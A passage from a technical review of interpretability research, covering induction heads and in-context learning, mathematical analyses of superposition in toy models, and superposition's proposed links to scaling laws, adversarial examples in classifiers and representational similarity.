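Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier deletion studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that also act as function vector heads. That could explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, but so could the use of tasks with the labels in the prompt, and Yin and Steinhardt didn't rerun those experiments. Their control is also imperfect because it spares only the heads with the top 2% of induction scores, and a function vector head with a fairly high score may still do some matching.

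### A necessary early step?

Induction heads might matter during training even if a finished model relies on other heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared in the Pythia models around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising. Many of the heads that became function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

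Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some heads' induction scores fall during training. Induction may be an early step that the model replaces once it learns a better mechanism. Or these heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall only because they attend to more things. The first explanation doesn't account for function vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second has trouble explaining why function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction matter so much. Watching heads change can't show whether the induction stage was necessary, so Yin and Steinhardt propose interfering with induction heads during training.

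In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) intervened by changing the training text. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They applied the method to the weights of a single induction head rather than the whole model. In Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, the most influential examples were full of repetition: XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless repeated strings.

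They then retrained the models without the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the text, and the induction heads formed later. When they repeated those examples instead, the heads formed sooner. With either change, the heads eventually reached similar scores. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. The heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the examples from the period of formation, so no small set of examples is essential.

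In the 14-million-parameter model, heads kept their roles, and their induction scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others strengthened, and one head's score fell by 0.26, as if another head had taken over its function. Chen and colleagues leave this as an open question. They also traced influential examples in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain those models. The repetition in those examples was more abstract, such as lists built on one template.

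Whenever the heads formed sooner or later, in-context learning shifted the same way. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence for Anthropic's hypothesis. But they measured in-context learning only by falling loss, and they changed the training text instead of altering only the heads. Less repetition in the text also means less training on anything else the model learns from repetition. They acknowledge that such hidden causes are possible.

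Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a more direct test. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, one normally and one with a method they call Hapax. Whenever a pair of tokens recurred in the context, Hapax left the second token of the pair out of the loss, so training didn't reward copying it. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens. Excluding the same number at random barely affected copying.

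| | Normal training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose matching score ever passed 80%, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The last row is necessary because some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. The normally trained model lost accuracy when the examples excluded the right answer, so part of its apparent skill was copying. Both models learned the abstractive tasks at about the same point in training. The Hapax model also formed function vector heads and still depended on them.

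The Hapax model's advantage in the last row may be misleading. Six of its ten strongest matching heads lowered the score of the token they attended to, and suppressing repetition helps when the answer is never in the prompt. The roughly equal scores in the row above are more reliable evidence. They come mainly from one training run, but Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two more runs and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

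Hapax is strong evidence against the view that copying heads must suddenly form before a model can learn in context. It doesn't rule out a need for weaker matching, because some survived. Normal training may still turn induction heads into function vector heads, perhaps because they already attend to useful places, but a model can evidently develop them another way.

### A broader family of matching heads?

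The original hypothesis also covered heads that match similar rather than identical items. Later researchers have described heads that copy whole words rather than tokens, pick up relations between words, or match abstract variables.

Results on the word-pair task support this broader version. When the query was "mango shark", Crosbie and Shutova never included "mango monkey" among the examples, so the model had to match fruit with fruit. One of the strongest induction heads in Llama-3-8B attended from "grape" to words that had followed other fruits.

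Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Induction Heads* that a small network reuses half of the induction circuit when copying isn't enough. They trained it on three tasks that labelled the same 64 items differently. Each prompt showed four items with their labels from one task, then a new item. The network could memorise each task's labels, but it had to infer the task from the examples.

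Accuracy rose in three stages, each with its own circuit. At 30–40% accuracy, the network did not use the examples in the prompt and guessed which task applied. At about 75%, it used the labels but not the items they belonged to. At 100%, the first layer combined each item with its label, as a previous-token head would, and the second layer gathered information from all the pairs instead of copying one label.

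The middle stage works by elimination. Take a simpler version with two tasks and K items, in which no two items share a label within a task. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other must be right. The prompt shows four of the remaining K − 1 items, so this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network guesses:

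accuracy = ½ + 2/(K − 1)

The formula gives 79% for eight items and 56% for 32, and networks restricted to this circuit matched it almost perfectly. The circuit also keeps working when the labels are shuffled among the examples. That may explain why language models often do well on few-shot prompts with random labels.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, but the circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth curve in a large model therefore doesn't rule out sudden changes in its circuits. Minegishi and colleagues found a similar split between layers in GPT2-XL, where earlier layers joined reviews to their labels and later layers attended to the labels. They only observed attention in this model, so they don't know whether it is necessary for the task.

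Some in-context learning doesn't use this kind of matching. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, a network that has memorised its Markov chains pools information from the whole sequence, identifies which chain produced it, and retrieves that chain's probabilities. The broader hypothesis also becomes harder to refute as more kinds of attention head count as relatives of the induction head. Every attention head compares queries with keys, so if any head that finds relevant earlier tokens qualifies, almost no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

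### How far the claim stands

Anthropic's claim is best supported when in-context learning is measured by falling loss. Under Hapax, the usual improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens did not develop, but for tokens that copying couldn't predict, later context helped both models about equally. Copying therefore seems to account for most of the measured improvement, at least in a model with a billion parameters. But copying doesn't depend on attention alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small models, deleting the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head hurt copying about as much as deleting the head itself, or more, though the block is a much larger part of the model.

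Induction heads probably don't account for most few-shot learning in models above a billion parameters, unless the answer can be copied from the prompt. None of these studies deleted induction heads from a model larger than 20 billion parameters, so the claim about models of "any size" remains untested above that.

How much a model relies on induction heads depends on how it is built as well as on its size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with two others trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One began with four layers and grew by duplicating them, which also duplicated its early induction heads. The other ran the same block of layers twice. Deleting induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in these two models than in the standard one, although function vector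 heads remained important.

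## Can the toy model of superposition be solved mathematically?

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues asked whether any model of superposition has a closed-form solution, and whether its phase changes are connected to those in compressed sensing. Tom McGrath's calculation covered two features in one dimension. With thousands of features, there are too many weights to solve for one by one, so some researchers switched to a simpler model, and others looked for a few quantities that determine the loss regardless of the individual weights.

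### Dividing a fixed capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated superposition as a problem of allocating limited capacity among features. A feature's capacity, Cᵢ, is its share of a dimension, the same quantity Anthropic called Dᵢ. It ranges from 0 for an ignored feature to 1 for a feature that overlaps with no other, and the capacities add up to at most m, the number of hidden dimensions.

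Suppose that extra capacity never increases the loss, so that the best network uses all of it. Take two features that each have a fraction of a dimension. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one than for the other, then moving some to that feature lowers the total loss, and the allocation wasn't the best one. At the best allocation, all features with fractional capacity must therefore have the same marginal return:

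−∂L/∂Cᵢ = λ

A feature gets a whole dimension if its return is still above λ once it has one, and gets nothing if its return is below λ from the start. This explains why many features in Anthropic's experiments had a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

Features share dimensions only if giving a feature more capacity brings diminishing returns. If the returns increase instead, each transfer of capacity from one feature to another makes the next transfer more worthwhile, until the first feature has no capacity left or the second has a whole dimension.

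To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model. It has to output a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using fewer neurons than features, where each neuron squares its input and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Once the lengths of the directions are at their best values, the marginal return is

−∂L/∂Cᵢ = 2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

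κ is the kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. If κ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish and features can share. If κ is below 3, returns increase and the m most important features take a dimension each.

Sparsity raises the kurtosis. For a feature that is active with probability p and then takes a value drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, κ = 9/(5p), so sharing dimensions can help once p is below 0.6. Suppose six features with p = 0.05, and so κ = 36, are represented by three neurons, and five of them are equally important. The sixth then shares dimensions as long as its importance is between about 0.09 and 2.3 times that of each of the others.

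The argument about marginal returns is general, but this formula applies only to the squaring model. In Anthropic's model, features stay close to a capacity of 1/2 over a wide range of settings, whereas in the squaring model capacity changes smoothly from 0 to 1.

Scherlis and colleagues traced the difference to geometry. They proved that weights using all their capacity must divide the features into blocks at right angles, with the directions inside each block spread evenly. Anthropic's model forms many small blocks, such as opposite pairs and polygons, while the squaring model forms one large block. With small blocks, one can choose the axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features, but in a large block every neuron mixes many. The choice of architecture may therefore affect how hard a network is to interpret.

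### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

In these models, neurons become polysemantic because there are more features than dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even in a network with at least one neuron for every feature.

Their network resembles Anthropic's, but it has no biases, receives one feature at a time, and is trained with a penalty proportional to the size of its hidden activations. Training the network to reconstruct its input increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty pushes all weights towards zero with equal strength. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one for which it had the largest weight at the start.

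Two features start out with the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses its place there. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features stay. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so training should leave about

n² / 4m

polysemantic neurons. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64. With 4,096 neurons it gives 4, and experiments across this range roughly agreed. To expect fewer than one, the network would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature. Giving a layer one neuron per feature is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of polysemanticity.

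A commenter on the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If they sometimes did, sharing a neuron would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them. The commenter expected polysemanticity to then fall sharply, perhaps to zero. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They had not tested how rarely features must occur together for the result to hold. They also acknowledged that networks seldom use this penalty, though their later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

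The result weakens one argument for superposition, because a polysemantic neuron in a language model is not enough to show that the model has more features than dimensions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this claim requires showing that more features than dimensions can be read back. Lecomte and colleagues left open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental.

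### Thousands of identical features

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, returned to Anthropic's model and assumed that all features are equally important and equally sparse. They also let the network use separate matrices for compressing and reading out. The output for feature i is then

x′ᵢ = ReLU(a(xᵢ + νᵢ) + b)

where a is the strength with which the feature reaches its own output and νᵢ is the interference from all the others. With many features, νᵢ is the sum of many small contributions, so it closely follows a normal distribution. The bias b can cancel its mean, which leaves only its spread, σ. Since the features are interchangeable, a, b and σ are the same for all of them, and the loss depends on these three numbers alone.

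Trained networks fit this description. In one with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, a was 1.29 and b was −0.18. Both varied by only about 0.01 from feature to feature. The overlaps between different features looked like random noise.

The network can choose a and b freely, but σ has a minimum. Take n directions of length one in m dimensions. The matrix of their overlaps, WᵀW, has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are non-zero. The squares of all its entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues all equal n/m. That gives n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining n(n − 1) entries gives

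average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is about 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions. This is a version of the Welch bound, a result from 1974 about sets of signals. It holds for any set of directions, including those in a language model.

Cowsik and colleagues proved a similar bound for networks with separate matrices. They then constructed weights that reach the minimum without any training, and found the best a and b numerically. The loss matched that of trained networks. Because the construction uses so little randomness, the weights form a fractal pattern that looks like a Persian rug, but the pattern has no effect on the loss. Examining the individual weights of such a network would reveal nothing about how it works.

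The paper also argues that, at high sparsity, replacing the ReLU with another function of each output could improve the loss by at most a constant factor. In its solution, a and b still have to be found numerically, so it is not quite a closed form. The solution also requires all features to be treated the same way. In smaller networks, a varied widely between features when p and m/n were both low. Cowsik and colleagues attributed this to the small number of features, and the variation generally shrank as they added more.

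### From some features to all of them

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that even large networks can treat identical features unequally. They trained Anthropic's model on n = 10,000 equally important features. On average, Ē = 50 features were active in each input, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2.

In narrow networks the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Some had directions with a length of about 1, and the rest had directions with almost no length. As the width m increased, more features joined the first group, until the second was empty. To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues used

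r = (Σ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

which equals the size of the first group if its directions are equally long and the others vanish. Even in narrow networks r was larger than m, so there was superposition at every width they examined.

They call the change a continuous phase transition because the fraction of represented features, r/n, rises to 1 without a jump, even though each feature is either represented or not. The two-feature network, by contrast, jumps from one solution to another.

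The width at which every feature is represented, m*, follows from comparing two costs. If the network ignores a feature, it makes an error whenever that feature is active. This happens with probability Ē/n, and the mean square of the feature's strength is 4/3, so the cost is about

(4/3) · Ē/n

whatever the width.

If the network represents the feature, it has to deal with interference. About Ē other features are active at once, and each contributes an average squared overlap of 1/m times 4/3. The interference therefore has a variance of about 4Ē/3m. On any input nearly all features are inactive, and the network needs a negative bias to keep their outputs at zero. Normally distributed noise exceeds β standard deviations with a probability that falls roughly as e^(−β²/2). The best bias makes such false alarms about as rare as active features, which means

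β² ≈ 2 ln(n/Ē)

or about 3.3 standard deviations in this case.

The same bias also lowers the outputs of active features. The network can compensate by lengthening their directions, but one length cannot be right for both weak and strong values. For strengths between 0 and 2, a quarter of the squared bias remains as error. Multiplying this by the probability that the feature is active gives the cost of representing it:

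(Ē/n) · ¼ · 2 ln(n/Ē) · 4Ē/3m = (2/3) · (Ē²/nm) · ln(n/Ē)

The two costs are equal at m = ½ Ē ln(n/Ē), or about 132 dimensions. But each additional feature also causes interference for all the features already represented, which doubles its cost. Adding the last feature therefore pays only at twice that width:

m* ≈ Ē ln(n/Ē)

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this is about 265. The constant in front is 1 for these strengths and differs for other distributions. The trained networks represented all features at widths of 350 and above.

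The critical width depends much more on how many features are active than on how many exist. It is 265 when 50 of 10,000 features are active. Doubling the number of active features to 100 raises it to about 461, while increasing the total to a million, with 50 still active, raises it only to about 495.

The scaling is more reliable than the exact number. The derivation assumes weak interference, but at a width of 265 the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the average strength of an active feature. The formula also predicts that the transition comes later when feature strengths vary more, but in experiments it came earlier. A numerical version of the theory, which does not assume weak interference, correctly predicted the earlier transition.

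Below m*, most of the loss comes from ignored features, so extra width reduces it only slightly. Well above m*, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m, a rate that Liu and Gore had already compared with the loss of language models. The trained networks had slightly lower loss than the theory predicts because their interference was not quite normally distributed. Large positive errors, which pass through the ReLU, were rarer than large negative ones, which it removes. This difference fades as m/n gets smaller, so in that limit Cowsik and colleagues' three numbers are enough.

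Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others. The network then represented the rarest features last, which raised the critical width. But the loss fell, because frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference. These results all come from the toy model, mostly with features that occur independently. Guo and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders could help test the predictions in language models, but they did not try this.

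### The link to compressed sensing

The formula for m* has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit of k log(n/k) measurements, with Ē in place of k. The standard recovery method fails abruptly below that limit, so this is a connection of the kind Elhage and colleagues asked about. Above the compressed-sensing limit, a search for a sparse list that fits the measurements recovers the original exactly. The toy model, however, has only one ReLU step and still makes errors above m*, although they shrink with width. Below m*, the model's best solution leaves out some features entirely.

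The width a layer needs therefore depends on how its features are decoded. Shi and colleagues compare several decoders. A single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as k² to approximately recover every combination of k active features out of n, as Garg and colleagues proved in 2026. Sparse optimisation, the method used in compressed sensing, needs a width that grows as k log(n/k). For 50 active features out of 10,000, k² is 2,500 and k ln(n/k) is about 265, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithmic factors.

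For a ReLU, the answer also depends on which features are active together. If three features are arranged in a triangle in two dimensions, the model can recover the input exactly when only one is active. When all three are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved when the ReLU step succeeds. They simplified the task by making every feature either 0 or 1 and asking only that ReLU(WᵀWx + b) be positive for exactly the active features. With features active at random with probability p, a suitable bias turns the input to the ReLU into

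‖Wᵢ‖²(xᵢ − ½) + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)(xⱼ − p)

The first term is positive if feature i is active and negative if it isn't. The output has the right sign as long as the second term, the interference, is smaller than ½‖Wᵢ‖². Ivanitskiy and colleagues bounded the probability that this fails for any feature. If the directions are evenly spread and no two overlap much, the network identifies the active features with high probability as long as there are no more than about m/log n of them.

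This is close to the scaling that Guo and colleagues found, but the theorem uses a stricter standard and has much larger constants. It requires more than 5,800 dimensions to guarantee that all 10,000 outputs are right on 99% of inputs, with an average of 50 active features. The transition at 265 dimensions is in average error, which can be low despite many small mistakes. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a narrower network might succeed.

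If the network has to be right for *every* pattern of up to k active features, k can grow only about as fast as √m, where m is the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a test for this that uses only the overlaps between directions, and they solved one case exactly, the equiangular tight frame, in which all pairs of directions overlap by the same amount, the smallest the Welch bound allows. If such a frame has n directions and n is greater than m + 1, the largest k is half of √(m(n − 1)/(n − m)), after rounding the square root up and the half down. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, the square root is 7 and k is 3. They also show a network of this size correctly identifying a particular set of six active features, but no choice of bias works for every set of six.

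These theorems apply to any set of directions, however a network came to have them. Applying them to a language model would require knowing its feature directions, and its features would have to be either on or off. The theorems do not prove that training finds suitable weights, but the weights they require resemble those that Cowsik and colleagues measured in trained toy models. Both have small overlaps and nearly equal negative biases.

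## What does superposition explain beyond the toy model?

If trained networks store features in superposition, interference between those features should affect how well the networks perform and how they fail. Researchers outside Anthropic have used superposition to explain why wider language models predict text better, why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and why two networks with the same features can look different. Each explanation starts from a toy model, so each also needs evidence from networks that weren't designed to show superposition.

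### Scaling laws in the toy model

As language models grow, their loss falls along a predictable curve called a scaling law. With enough data, a model with N parameters has a loss of roughly

L = C/N^α + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that remains at any size, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls. Many theories derive α from the data. If the frequencies of features follow a power law, and larger models learn rarer features, the loss follows a power law too.

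In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argued that this holds only when there is little superposition. The three MIT researchers trained Anthropic's network on up to 10,240 features that differed in frequency, usually with an average of one active per input. To vary superposition without changing the data, they adjusted weight decay, which is routinely used to shrink every weight slightly at each training step. Positive decay removed the directions of rarer features, so the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions. Negative decay pulled every direction towards a length of one, so the network represented all the features.

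With weak superposition, the network ideally restores the m most frequent features and ignores the rest. Active features have a mean square strength of 4/3, so the loss is

L ≈ (4/3) Σ_{i>m} pᵢ

where pᵢ is the frequency of the i-th most common feature. If pᵢ falls as 1/iᵃ, with a above 1 and far more features than dimensions, the loss falls as 1/m^(a−1). At a = 1.2, doubling the width removes only 13% of it. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly instead, the loss did not follow a power law.

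With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for all three kinds of frequency distribution, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. This is because the error from interference grows with the square of the overlap between two directions, and when features far outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least about 1/m (the Welch bound). If overlaps stay near this bound, the squared errors are proportional to 1/m, whatever the feature frequencies.

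At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can overlap this little in every pair. In the trained networks, up to about m²/2 of the more frequent features had overlaps near the bound, and the others overlapped more. The loss from those others falls, at worst, as 1/m^(2(a−1)). The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), so the 1/m rule held until a reached about 1.5.

The argument does not fully explain that result. If the losses from the two groups were simply added, the slower-falling loss would eventually dominate and give the *smaller* exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the error to whichever group lets the loss fall faster, but they call the rule an observation and have not solved the model. They also used negative weight decay, which pushes the network to represent every feature. Without it, Guo and colleagues later saw the 1/m rule only above a critical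 width.

### The test on language models

The last matrix in a language model has one row per token, and multiplying a row by the final residual stream gives that token's logit. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and these rows as their directions. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's row had shrunk to zero, even though tokens far outnumber dimensions, which they took as evidence of strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

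Language models minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error, so the argument needs another step. Suppose the final state points exactly along token i's row. When the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is approximately

½ e^(−‖Wᵢ‖) Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ/‖Wᵢ‖)²

The lengths of the rows barely changed with model size, so this part should also fall as 1/m.

The frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i. For such data, the loss under weak superposition would be proportional to ln(n/m), where n is the number of distinct tokens and m is the model's width. With 50,000 tokens, widening a model from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would then remove about 18% of the width-dependent loss. The same change would remove half of it under strong superposition.

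Liu and colleagues fitted one exponent to all the models, with a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and dataset. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models built to study scaling, they calculated the exponent from two others. Loss falls with parameter count N as 1/N^0.35, and N grows with model width m as m^2.52, which gives 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are much closer to the exponent of 1 expected under strong superposition than to what is expected under weak superposition, though each is about two margins of error below 1.

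The test is narrow because it treats tokens as the features, and language models presumably have many other features, such as the language or subject of a text. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the head, not the intermediate layers. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a related objection, that WᵀW describes a single bottleneck and not how a deep network's output responds to its input. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth.

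### Other routes to the same exponent

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), Gore's group later addressed the problem of depth by fitting separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 reconstructed Chinchilla results. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width exponent moved closer to 1 once depth had its own term.

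They explain the depth exponent without superposition. In one Pythia model, the middle layers turned the activations of 99.6% of tokens by similar small angles, and successive changes were only weakly correlated. This suggests that many layers do much the same job with different errors. Averaging ℓ independent errors divides the mean squared error by ℓ, so the loss falls as 1/depth.

The same argument could apply to width. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier toy model in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise, so the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the width. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, but an exponent near 1 still can't show that superposition is the cause.

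Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined these results into a broader hypothesis:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, weighted by the size of the training steps. The researchers hypothesize that data and architecture change the coefficients but not the exponents. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³ and the loss falls as 1/N^(1/3), an exponent close to Chinchilla's 0.35. The Pythia results fit the formula, but the researchers estimated three constants for width and depth from only six models. They concede that this evidence is less conclusive than the evidence on training time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to the course of training. In its toy model, too, the exponents depend on the data when there is no superposition.

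Rival accounts start from the statistics of language. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how loss falls with the amount of training data. They use two measurements: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much uncertainty about the next token remains as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on two quite different collections of text, which is a stronger success than fitting an exponent afterwards. Because the formula concerns data rather than width, it conflicts with the broader hypothesis but not directly with the 1/m rule.

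Liu and Gore propose that each account is right at a different stage of training. They report that language statistics predict data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which fit early training, and that the exponent is closer to 1/3 later. In their view, the data matter most while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also covers limits on model size. It starts from the power law in word frequencies and derives a power law for vocabulary growth, then one for the information in longer stretches of text, and finally the scaling law. The derivation does not require superposition, but it leaves the values of the exponents to a future theory.

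Researchers could test these views against each other by training language models of several widths on texts with different feature frequencies. If interference sets the exponent, the exponent should stay near 1 unless the frequencies become very uneven. Shi and colleagues call for tests of this kind. Other researchers have begun to build on the idea. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) assumes that networks stay in superposition as they grow, and uses this assumption to model how many neurons match across separately trained networks.

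### Adversarial examples

Anthropic's toy model became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition set in. Sparsity normally keeps interference low, but an attacker can change many inputs slightly so that their errors add up. Suppose n directions of length one spread evenly in m dimensions. The squared overlaps of all of them with any one direction, including itself, add up to n/m. An attacker who changes each input in proportion to its overlap with a target feature can therefore shift that feature's reading, before the bias and ReLU, by

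ε√(n/m)

where ε is the size of the whole change. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is about 2.2 times the shift possible without superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, trained 30 copies of a network of this size on data of varying sparsity. When they constructed attacks as Anthropic had, the number of features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99. A standard gradient-based attack gave a similar trend but a clear dip where features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

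They also tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. At a given sparsity, this made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. Holding sparsity fixed makes this useful evidence, because the first experiment changed the sparsity of the data along with the amount of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in real image models, so they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, more accurately when it was trained to resist stronger attacks. The researchers interpret this as less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But lower reconstruction error is only indirect evidence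 of fewer overlapping features, and they could not change superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its vulnerability changed.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used another measure and found that adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. It estimates the effective number of features from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations, which is higher when activity is spread evenly across many features. This number could rise when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and it fell when the task was hard for the network's size. Both studies depend on what their autoencoders recover, so neither settles what adversarial training does to the features themselves.

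Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made superposition easier to control by studying the directions of classes. Their simplest network compresses evidence for k classes into m dimensions with a matrix E, then scores each class along a direction w. To raise class b over class a, an attacker should change the input in the direction

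δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

With superposition, a change to the evidence for one class also affects the evidence for others. Standard attacks matched the predicted direction with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without superposition, so the close match is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison of network widths is more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer.

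Their most original result concerns transfer, in which an attack designed for one model often works on another. They trained pairs of networks with seven classes in two dimensions and varied which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs were independent, each network arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

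The researchers then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They compared an attack's predicted and actual effects on the eight classes it wasn't aimed at.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on normal images | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
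| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Interference between classes shapes the attacks when the layer is very narrow, but explains little about them at ten dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that resistance to attacks stayed low and roughly constant across these widths. Overlap between class directions therefore can't be the main reason the widest of these models is vulnerable, although features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other.

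Stevinson and colleagues saw a similar pattern without the narrow layer when they increased weight decay. The activations occupied about 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay had reduced superposition in the scaling experiments because that network could drop rare features. A classifier that has to recognise all ten classes can't drop any, so compression brings them closer together.

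Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause, but their evidence for that comes mostly from toy models.

### Comparing networks and brains

Neuroscientists often ask whether two systems, such as an image model and a monkey's visual cortex, represent the same things. In representational similarity analysis, they show both systems the same stimuli, measure how similar each system's responses are for every pair of stimuli, and correlate the two sets of similarities. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed how superposition can distort this comparison.

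Suppose both systems have the same features z, but one responds with Az and the other with Bz. The similarity between the first system's responses to stimuli i and j is

(Azᵢ)·(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ

so it depends on the overlaps between feature directions, which make up the matrix G_A = AᵀA. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, the score for a large set of stimuli approaches

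Tr(G_A G_B) / √(Tr(G_A²) Tr(G_B²))

where Tr(G_A G_B) multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds them up. Linear centred kernel alignment, another common measure, has the same limit.

The effect appears when two networks each store four features in two dimensions. One stores feature 1 opposite feature 2 and feature 3 opposite feature 4, while the other pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both can recover the features equally well. Each network's matrix has four 1s on its diagonal and four −1s elsewhere, but the −1s are in different places. The numerator is therefore 4 and the denominator 8, so the score is 0.5 even though the networks store identical features.

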